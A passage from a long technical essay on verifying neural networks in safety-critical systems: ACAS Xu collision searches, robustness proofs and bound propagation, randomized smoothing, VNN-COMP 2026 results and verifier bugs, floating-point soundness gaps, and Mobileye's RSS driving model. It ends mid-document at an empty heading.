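A network that alternated every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn would never advise "clear of conflict", so it would satisfy property 3 every time. But the aircraft would weave slightly along an almost straight path into the intruder. A proof that rules this out must include the equations of motion and follow the whole sequence of advisories.

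Katz and colleagues did not claim that their properties ruled out collisions. They wrote that a possible next step was to prove that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. Three years later, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) still noted that "we lack a proof that no collision can happen". By then the ACAS Xu networks had become a standard test case for verification tools, but most of the verification work on them concerned open-loop properties.

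### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed-loop property. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

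One analysis used a *quantized* version of the system, which rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the networks. A computer can then run the networks on each rounded input, without needing a tool like Reluplex. In effect, the rounding turns the networks back into a large lookup table.

The program starts from every possible collision and works backwards. It computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and runs the networks at those positions. It keeps only the positions where the networks would have issued the advice that led to the collision, then repeats the process for the second before. If it reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, it has found a path from a safe start to a collision. If no positions remain before it reaches that distance, the quantized system is safe.

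The first attempt covered the full range of speeds, up to 1,200 feet per second for both aircraft, and usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such cases on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, a faster intruder comes from behind, and the system turns the aircraft back into danger when it is already moving clear of the intruder's path. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The intruder's actual direction has barely changed, and Bak and Tran consider the jump in the network's input a likely cause.

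They did prove that the quantized system avoids collisions in a narrower operating domain, where the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and intruders fly at any speed in the range. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner's usual cruising speed. The program also checked for collisions only once a second, and aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the danger zone in half a second. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the quantized system was unsafe, and a further search found a collision at 964 feet per second when the original networks were used.

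Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same ideal assumptions, in 100 batches of 1.5 million. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch contained 17 unsafe paths on average. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, because a collision also requires the aircraft to reach the same height at the right moment. A single batch of that kind would have had about a 93% chance of containing no failures. The simulations also missed whole classes of failure. Among the 150 million level encounters, no unsafe path involved an aircraft faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

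These results are consistent with the earlier risk estimates. Julian and colleagues sampled realistic manoeuvres with sensor noise, and roughly 150 encounters in a million ended in a near-collision, whether the aircraft used the table or the networks. A system can lower the total number of collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened, as Jeannin and colleagues had found with the airliner table. Bak and Tran searched only the networks, not the table they imitate, so their results do not show how many of the failures came from the compression. A slow aircraft might be unable to escape a fast intruder even when using the table.

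Other groups have proved closed-loop safety for parts of the problem. Bak and Tran describe one proof for a simpler system with smaller networks. The proof allowed for sensor errors and pilot delay but fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. Several other proofs cover the 45 networks, but only for small sets of starting positions.

### What the published standard uses

The networks never became part of the official system. In December 2020 the American standards body RTCA published DO-386, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu*, which is still the current edition. The algorithm volume of its European counterpart, EUROCAE's ED-275 (2020), refers readers elsewhere for "the process of optimizing the lookup tables". In a talk, Pagetti (2023) still presented the networks as a proposed replacement, to be paired with a "safety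 net" that takes over where the networks do not match the lookup tables well. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) explores such a hybrid design.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared the networks with the tables directly. Five of the networks gave the same advice as the tables in 92 to 99% of the states where no action was needed, but in only 57 to 70% of those where a turn was needed. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94% agreement on turns for their single large network. Part of the gap may be because the 2026 tables use a different grid from the one the networks were trained on.

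Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables. Property 8, which failed on the network, holds on the table. Properties 5 and 7 fail on the tables after some previous advisories, though not after the one that Katz and colleagues tested. The 2026 paper also reports failures of properties 1 and 2, but these are hard to interpret because both properties concern scores and the method records only the winning advisory. If a table breaks a property that experts thought desirable, someone has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong, a question Boniol and colleagues leave open.

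Their method stores the tables as *binary decision diagrams*, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that merge wherever they lead to the same answers. The result matches the tables at every grid point. The five diagrams take up about 12 MB in total, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables and well under the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues had allowed. For encounters with one intruder, engineers can therefore save memory without accepting the networks' approximation errors. With several intruders, ACAS Xu has to combine the scores for each one, but the diagrams no longer contain the scores.

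## What neural network verifiers prove

Each ACAS Xu network takes five inputs, such as the intruder's distance and heading, so engineers could write rules about them. A camera network takes pixel values instead. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and no single value means anything by itself.

A full specification for a pedestrian detector would require it to report a pedestrian for every image that shows one, and for no other image. Someone would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which images show a pedestrian. The definition would have to include a child half hidden behind a van and a person in a dinosaur costume, but exclude a poster of a person. Anyone who could write this definition could run it as a program instead of the network. People can label images, but the labels cover only the images they have seen.

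### Local robustness

Researchers therefore prove a different property, one that they can write down. They take a test image *x*₀ that a person has labelled *y*, and assume that a tiny change to the pixels cannot change what the image shows. Let *s*(*x*, *i*) be the network's score for label *i* on image *x*. In the standard definition, which Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, also use, the network is *locally robust* at *x*₀ if

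*s*(*x*, *y*) − *s*(*x*, *i*) > 0

for every other label *i* and every image *x* in which no pixel value differs from *x*₀ by more than *ε*. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, *ε* = 2/255 lets each value move by two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which few people would notice.

A proof of local robustness is a worst-case guarantee, and it covers far more images than anyone could test. For a small photograph with 3,072 pixel values, *ε* = 2/255 permits about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, but they are all nearly identical to one test image. The proof does not cover the next pedestrian the car meets, or even the same pedestrian one step to the left, because that step changes many pixels by much more than *ε*.

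A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, so researchers count only the test images that a network labels correctly and for which they can prove robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports figures for networks that a competitor trained specifically to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and 66.0% were both correct and provably robust at 2/255. A network trained for 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were both correct and provably robust. Robustness was proved separately for each image counted, but the percentages are empirical results for this test set.

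Some of the competition's tasks come closer to what a driver would want. One requires that at least one of a simplified object detector's boxes still marks the same object after any small change to the image. This does not rule out extra boxes around objects that aren't there. Another uses a second network to generate pictures of a car at a given distance, and the verifier must check whether the estimated distance stays roughly right over a range of distances and scenery. This property is more useful, but it covers only the pictures that the second network can generate. A third task allows for small movements of a robot's camera, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

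### Bound propagation with two neurons

Most current verifiers rely on *bound propagation*. They start with the range of each pixel value and work out, layer by layer, the range of everything the network computes from the pixels.

Suppose that an image has two pixels, *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, and the network has two neurons:

*a* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂),  *b* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂).

The score for "pedestrian" exceeds the score for "no pedestrian" by *a* − *b*, which is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The label stays the same as long as this margin is positive.

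With *ε* = 0.1, *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. So *a* is at least 0.8, *b* is at most 0.4, and the margin is at least 0.4. These few additions prove robustness for every permitted image.

With *ε* = 0.25, the same method gives *a* ≥ 0.5 and *b* ≤ 0.7, so the margin is at least −0.2, which is not enough to prove robustness. The bound is too pessimistic because the method doesn't keep track of the link between the two neurons. It combines the minimum of *a*, which requires *x*₁ to be dark, with the maximum of *b*, which requires *x*₁ to be bright, although both cannot happen in one image.

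*Linear bound propagation* keeps the link by bounding each neuron with a formula in the pixel values. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is always positive here, so *a* equals it exactly. The input to *b*, which is *x*₁ − *x*₂, ranges from −0.3 to 0.7. Over that range, *b* never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, 0.7 × (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.3). Therefore

*a* − *b* ≥ *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.7 × (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.3) = 0.3*x*₁ + 1.7*x*₂ − 0.21.

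The margin is smallest when both pixels are at their darkest, 0.35 and 0.15, where it equals 0.15. Because this minimum is positive, the proof succeeds.

| *ε* | Lower bound on the margin from ranges | Lower bound from lines | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

At *ε* = 0.3, even the lines are not quite enough to prove robustness, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases, as Reluplex did. If *b* is off, the margin is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 0.4. If *b* is on, the margin is 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust. At *ε* = 0.4, *x*₂ and the margin can both fall to zero, so the property fails.

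The bounds may be too wide but never too narrow. If the lower bound is positive, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier has to split further or stop without an answer. Each split can double the work. When the competitor who trained the CIFAR-10 networks ran a leading verifier on six such networks, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

### Randomized smoothing

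In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter took a route that does not require looking inside the network, so it also works for large ones. They add random noise to every pixel, with standard deviation *σ*, and run the network on many noisy copies of the image. The final answer is the label that comes up most often. If the winning label has a probability *p* above one half under the noise, no change to the image smaller than

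*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. Here the size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of labels, in which a flat boundary separates the images that the network labels "pedestrian" from all the others. If a share *p* of the noisy copies falls on the "pedestrian" side, the original image is *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*) away from the boundary. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary must reach it before the share drops to one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no other arrangement lets the attacker succeed with a smaller change.

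Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a real network, so researchers estimate it from a sample. Suppose that *σ* is 0.25 and the network labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "pedestrian". Then *p* is at least 0.989, with a 0.001 chance that this bound is wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. Within this radius, an attacker could change one pixel value by more than half its range, or all 150,528 values of a larger image by 0.0015 each, which is less than half a brightness step.

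The certificate is itself statistical, with a chance of up to 0.001 of being false because the sample was unrepresentative. Among 10,000 certificates, about ten may therefore be false, and nobody can tell which. This risk is easy to reduce. In the example, cutting it to one in a million still leaves a radius of 0.57. The radius is harder to improve, since it would have been only 0.95 even if all 100,000 copies had agreed. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images.

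The certificate also applies to the vote, not to the original network. A car that relied on the certificate would have to run the network on many noisy copies of every camera frame, and there would still be a small chance that the sample was unrepresentative.

### How far verifiers had come by 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample or leave it undecided. In July 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

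The total depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nearly a third of it came from one set of questions about sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). The winner's results on five other sets varied widely.

| Networks | Parameters in each network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, for photographs in 1,000 categories | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
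| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | up to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The tools have become much faster on ACAS Xu. Reluplex could take days to check a single property, but in 2026 three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each. VGG-16 is about 10,000 times larger than the ACAS Xu networks, but some of its questions allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but their designers had removed the questions that a simple method could answer. No tool could prove any of the 45 properties for the three traffic sign networks, although two of those networks are over 95% accurate on ordinary German test images.

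When engineers can fully specify the desired behaviour, the same tools can prove more than local robustness. The 2026 questions included learned barrier functions, which the tools had to check over whole ranges of two to six state variables.

### Answers that nobody can check

In the competition, a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an undecided question scores zero. An uncertain answer therefore raises the expected score only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right, or if nobody can show that it is wrong.

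The second condition matters because the organizers usually do not know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organizers check by running the network on it. A tool that reports a proof supplies no comparable evidence, so an incorrect report earns 10 points unless another tool finds a counterexample.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in 2026. Agate gave 955, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58, while the winner gave one. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Agate's developer blamed a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

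The transformer questions show the limits of this scoring. ACT, a tool that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the next best tool reported 123. The designers had filtered out images for which an attack could find a counterexample, so rivals had little chance of refuting a false proof. ACT's proofs may be correct, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. In 2023, the verifier Marabou also reported 100% on a set of transformer questions from the same designers, and that result later turned out to be unsound.

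"Verified" also covers different kinds of evidence. The developer of SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches for the worst outputs, describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition results still list 204 of these answers in the same column as other tools' proofs. Two more entrants, NNV and n2v, include a method based on conformal prediction that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

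### Planting counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues supplied the missing answers by building networks with known flaws. For each chosen input, they picked a nearby point and trained the network to misclassify it by a narrow margin, while also training it to resist attacks everywhere else in the neighbourhood. They then attacked the finished networks with up to 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the planted points that no attack had found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. A verifier has a bug if it reports that a network is robust throughout a neighbourhood containing one of that network's counterexamples.

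Three well-known verifiers produced such claims. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for networks with *average pooling*, which replaces blocks of neighbouring values with their mean. Both computed bounds with the same library, which was correct only for blocks that don't overlap. When blocks overlapped, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly certified nearly all the flawed transformers as robust, and its developers could only guess why.

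No tool made a false claim on the plain fully connected and convolutional networks, so the bugs were confined to less common operations. People often trust verifiers because several of them agree, but the shared library undermines that reason. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed together, much like the program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The developers fixed the library after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. One of those colleagues, Huan Zhang, also advises the α,β-CROWN team.

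### The ideal network and the deployed one

Even a verifier without bugs can prove a property of an ideal network instead of the one a computer runs. The ideal network computes with real numbers, but a computer uses *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. Unlike Reluplex, many later verifiers keep their own calculations sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the range always contains the ideal network's exact output.

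Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that this does not make the result sound for the deployed network. The reason is that floating-point sums depend on their order. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ can leave it unchanged:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

A neuron may add up thousands of terms. The order in which they are added depends on the processor, the software library and how many images the computer handles at once. On parallel hardware, it can also change from run to run. Szász and colleagues showed that if every order is possible, a verifier that follows one order can compute a range that excludes the result of adding in another order. Every verifier they tested approved networks that could misbehave once deployed.

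The same problem has also arisen without anyone causing it deliberately. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. The organizers scored the 2025 contest twice. The verifier NNV had no wrong answers when counterexamples had to violate the property exactly, but 19 when they could miss by up to a millionth.

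The 2026 rules are stricter. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organizers compute the output with fixed software on an ordinary processor. A counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if this output violates the property exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample and a tool that claims a proof both get full points, even though their answers contradict each other. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, and say that no version of it could settle such borderline cases independently of the software.

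### Closing the gap

Engineers can make the deployed network more predictable by having it always add numbers in the same known order. A verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding then gives valid bounds. Szász and colleagues also mention *fixed-point* arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order unless they grow too large for the format, and the rounding error in other operations has a known limit.

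Another approach is to allow for rounding in the certificate. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, started from a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. It multiplies *ε* by a Lipschitz constant to bound how far the margin between two labels can fall, and issues a certificate if the margin is larger than that bound. Murray found that rounding errors can produce false certificates even though the bound is usually too pessimistic. On normally trained networks, the false certificates involved input changes of about two millionths or less. At distances used in practice, such as 0.3 for images of handwritten digits, a search around the test images found none.

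Murray then altered the digit network's weights to magnify its rounding errors. The network's accuracy hardly changed, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Rounding errors may be harmless in most networks, but a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot detect the networks where they are not.

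Murray's own method requires a larger margin, to allow for the most that rounding could change the margin anywhere within the permitted distance. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. The number of images both correctly classified and certified fell only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, has confirmed the theory, but the certifier that Murray ran is a separate, unverified Python program.

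*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses a wider version of the problem. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a standard file format and give the file to a verifier. Each conversion can change the network slightly, for example in how it treats the edges of an image, so the verifier may prove a property of a network that differs from the one in use. In TorchLean, engineers define the network inside the proof assistant Lean. They use the same definition, with explicit rules for floating-point rounding, to run the network and to compute bounds. Outside verifiers can still do the hard searching, but Lean checks the certificates they produce, so a bug in a verifier cannot cause a false proof to be accepted. VNN-COMP's organizers also hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds. TorchLean's guarantee does not cover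 the fast routines that run on the graphics processor, a limit George and colleagues state openly.

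## Mobileye's formal safety model for driving

Driving decisions are easier to specify than the contents of a camera image. Once a car knows the position and speed of everything around it, it can use physics to calculate a safe distance. In 2017 three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance cameras that Intel bought that year, proposed proving that a driverless car's decisions are safe and relying on statistics only for its perception. They set out their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017).

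### The case against counting miles

By the paper's figures, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed that society would expect machines to be a thousand times better, which means one fatality per billion hours. Their Lemma 1 concerns a car that crashes with probability *p* in each hour, where *p* is below 0.1, and a tester who drives it for 1/*p* hours. The chance that the tester sees no crash is

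(1 − *p*)^(1/*p*) ≥ e⁻² ≈ 0.135.

A car that kills someone once per billion hours therefore has at least a 13.5% chance, and in fact about a 37% chance, of a clean record over a billion test hours. That record would look the same as that of a car that never crashes. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and the rule of three would require 90 billion miles for 95% confidence. The count starts again if an engineer changes even one line of the planning software.

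The paper also rejects simulation as a way round this. Suppose engineers show that a simulator correctly predicts one planner's crash rate, then write a new planner that very occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre, which confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulator will miss these crashes if its simulated drivers don't react as real ones would, even though the earlier validation was sound. Perception is easier to test offline, because a recorded street looks much the same whichever planner is driving, so the paper treats perception and planning separately.

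### The safe distance

RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should take care where they cannot see well and avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another.

For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*B*),

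or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v* that of the front car. The rear car takes up to *ρ* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* in that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car never brakes harder than *B*. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 1 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², then

*d* = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 56.5 metres.

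When the gap falls to *d*, the rear car must make what the paper calls a *proper response*. For *ρ* seconds it may accelerate at no more than *a*, and it must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula allows enough room for this even if the front car brakes as hard as it can from the first moment. A crash can't happen unless the gap first falls to *d*, so a car that always responds properly never hits the car in front.

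The car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each neighbour and obeys the strictest. The definitions ensure that these limits never contradict each other, so the car does not have to analyse every combination of neighbours.

The planner can still use machine learning. It chooses among about 10,000 manoeuvres, such as overtaking a particular car, and a learned function can help to score them. The RSS limits apply to whichever manoeuvre scores best, so a bad score can make the ride slow or uncomfortable but can't invalidate the safety proof. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, notes that this fits the Simplex architecture, with the proper response as the simple backup controller. He thinks it helps with two problems. Engineers would struggle to prove that a controller full of learned parts obeys RSS by itself, and they would need a proved rule for every kind of traffic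 situation. With a backup controller, they can at least guarantee safety in the situations for which they have a rule.

### Crashes that the guarantee permits

No planner can rule out every crash, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot escape if its neighbours swerve into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore prove the weaker guarantee that the car never causes a crash, provided that the proof's assumptions hold and the car perceives the road correctly. A road user is responsible for a crash if it broke the RSS rules beforehand. The paper also proves that there would be no crashes if everyone followed the rules.

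This is a worst-case guarantee, but the cases it covers depend on the numbers in the formula. Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, perhaps to avoid a child. The rear car, 56.5 metres behind and unable to brake harder than 4 m/s², hits it at 23 km/h. Under RSS the front car is responsible because it braked harder than the rules allow, even though the model starts from the idea that being hit from behind is not your fault.

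In another of the paper's examples, a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing because her light is red. The approaching car may assume that she will stay on the pavement, so it does not slow down. If she steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible, and the guarantee would hold even if she died. Human drivers make the same assumption, and traffic would hardly move if they didn't, but a passenger who hears that a car is "provably safe" may not expect the guarantee to depend on it.

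Sometimes nobody is clearly responsible for a crash. A car follows another at a safe distance, and the front car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower cannot swerve because there is traffic beside it, so it hits the stationary vehicle. RSS had allowed the follower to assume that the front car was leaving itself room to stop. The front car broke the rules but was not involved in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

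Blame was prominent from the start. According to the 2017 announcement that the Edge AI and Vision Alliance republished, the formula ensures that a car "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed". Hasuo explains that RSS appeals to manufacturers commercially because they face open-ended liability, which RSS would limit. They therefore have a financial interest in the parameter values, which regulators would set under the 2017 paper's proposal.

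### Where the proof gives way to statistics

The proof requires a correct picture of the road, which comes from learned components. For these, the paper borrows the idea of *probably approximately correct* learning from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Let *s* be the true scene and *ŝ* the scene as the car perceives it. Let π(*s*) be the manoeuvre that the planner chooses for a scene, and let *Q* score a manoeuvre in a given scene. The perception system qualifies if

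Pr( *Q*(*s*, π(*ŝ*)) ≥ *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) − *ε* ) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, perception errors lead to a manoeuvre that is at most *ε* worse than the best one. It makes sense to measure perception errors by their effect on driving, because the same error can be harmless or serious. If the car misplaces a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead by 5 metres, the error is only about 3% of the distance, but it may put the vehicle on the roadside instead of in the car's lane. At 30 m/s, the car has to start braking at 3 m/s² immediately if the vehicle is in its lane.

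The probability refers to scenes that human drivers recorded, not to those the car will meet when it drives itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that any reasonable planner changes the scenes only slightly and that engineers can adjust the data to compensate, but they give no measurements to support this.

Dangerous mistakes have a stricter target. A *miss* treats a dangerous situation as safe, while a *ghost* treats a safe situation as dangerous and may cause the car to brake hard in front of following traffic. The target is at most one such mistake per billion hours, and testing for it directly would bring back the billion hours that the proof was meant to avoid. The paper's solution is to build three perception subsystems on different technologies and to take a majority vote. It requires that for any two of them, and for misses and ghosts separately,

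Pr(both fail) ≤ *c* × Pr(first fails) × Pr(second fails).

If the failures are independent, the condition holds with *c* = 1. A larger *c* allows them to coincide more often. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three subsystems fail together, and there are three possible pairs. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability at most *p* per hour, the vote misses a danger with probability at most 3*cp*² and makes either kind of mistake with probability at most 6*cp*². With *c* = 1, the target requires *p* to be about 1 in 77,000 per hour. This is the basis for the paper's claim that about 100,000 hours of data are enough when each subsystem is tested separately.

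The argument now depends on *c*, but the paper gives no value for it. Instead, it describes how the sensors fail in different conditions. Radar copes with bad weather but reacts to irrelevant metal objects, while the opposite is true of cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), but a camera tends to miss objects in fog, while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. These differences are good reasons to expect fewer joint failures, but they do not show that *c* is close to 1. Subsystems can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the sensors. For instance, an overturned lorry may be rare in the training data of every subsystem.

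A small overlap in failures is enough to invalidate the argument. If two subsystems each fail 10⁻⁴·⁵ times per hour (about once in 32,000 hours) and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻⁹, which meets the target. If 1% of each subsystem's failures coincide with a failure of the other, the joint rate is 0.01 × 10⁻⁴·⁵ = 10⁻⁶·⁵ per hour. This is about 300 times the target, which corresponds to a *c* of about 300 in the formula.

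Testers would be unlikely to notice, as Butler and Finelli had warned about redundant software. In 100,000 hours of driving with both subsystems running, each would fail about three times, and the chance of seeing even one joint failure would be about 3%. The introduction to the 2017 paper nevertheless says the method "guarantees" a one-in-a-billion probability of fatality per hour. That guarantee holds only if the independence condition does, and the evidence for it is a plausible argument about sensors.

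The method is more robust when the target is modest. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) sets a goal of 10 million hours between failures and proposes two subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they are independent, they fail together once in 100 million hours. If 1% of their failures coincide, they fail together once in a million hours. That misses the goal, but it is still 20 times longer than the time between injury crashes for human drivers, which the paper gives as 50,000 hours.

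BMW's Personal Pilot L3 also compares separate sensor channels. It switches to a fallback path if the car violates two or more safety constraints, each calculated from a single channel. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes the system, concludes that each channel must keep its original level of integrity even with redundancy. Mobileye, by contrast, relies on redundancy to allow each subsystem a higher failure rate.

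### Checking the proofs by machine

The 2017 paper gives pen-and-paper proofs, some of them only sketches. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) rewrote the basic rules precisely enough for a theorem prover and found a few inconsistencies. They also noted that the safe-distance rule assumes each car knows every other car's exact speed at all times, whereas real sensors measure it with a delay. None of the nine automatic verification tools they examined could even express the problem.

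In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, a prover that needs human guidance, to prove that two cars in one lane never collide if they follow RSS, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that the RSS safe distance is the smallest possible, since with any shorter gap some permitted behaviour ends in a crash. They then translated simple controllers into Python, preserving the proof except for rounding errors. From the same model they derived monitors that raise an alarm when the cars stop behaving as the model expects, which is useful because the model leaves out tyre friction. They left sideways movement, including cutting in, to future work.

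### Choosing the parameters

The proof holds for any parameter values as long as *B* is larger than *b*, but only some values make the car useful. The table changes one value at a time in the example where both cars travel at 20 m/s.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| The rear car responds in 0.3 s instead of 1 s | 34.1 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
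| The front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| The rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s² | 238 m |

At this speed, a gap of 56.5 metres is 2.8 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers commonly leave less than 1.5 seconds, so a car with cautious settings would constantly leave room for others to cut in. The proof remains valid with optimistic settings, but its assumptions fail more often.

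Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what happens when the condition of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the weather vary. Jack Weast worked at Intel and had helped write up the RSS paper, so the criticism came partly from inside. They found that allowing for the worst case may make the car much more timid, and that in some situations nobody can guarantee safety. Guaranteeing it is especially hard when conditions change during braking, for example when the rear car reaches a patch of ice after the front car has crossed it.

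They also extended the formula to cover crashes midway through braking. The original compares only where the two cars stop, which is sufficient if the front car brakes harder. But suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a loaded lorry that can manage only 4. With those figures, the formula requires a gap of 1.25 metres. In the worst case the car closes 7.5 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so it hits the lorry, even though its own stopping point would have been behind the lorry's.

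Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into many small ones, each with its own parameter values. Engineers can then prove safety inside each small domain where a proof is possible. The guarantee becomes probabilistic only when conditions change, because the car may fail to notice that it has moved from one domain to another.

A strict distance rule can also cause problems as a backup. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which proposes a rival design, compared several architectures in tests with faulty perception. The RSS version could not continue its journey in either test where an object stayed in front of the car, and its interventions required braking at 8 m/s².

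In its 2017 paper, Mobileye hoped regulators would settle the parameter values, but they have not. The closest thing to an agreed basis is IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022. Hasuo described a draft of it as a particularly notable use of RSS. The standard lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard the car in front may brake, but it does not set their values, so two manufacturers can both follow it and choose different safe distances.

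### Mobileye's claim in 2025 and 2026

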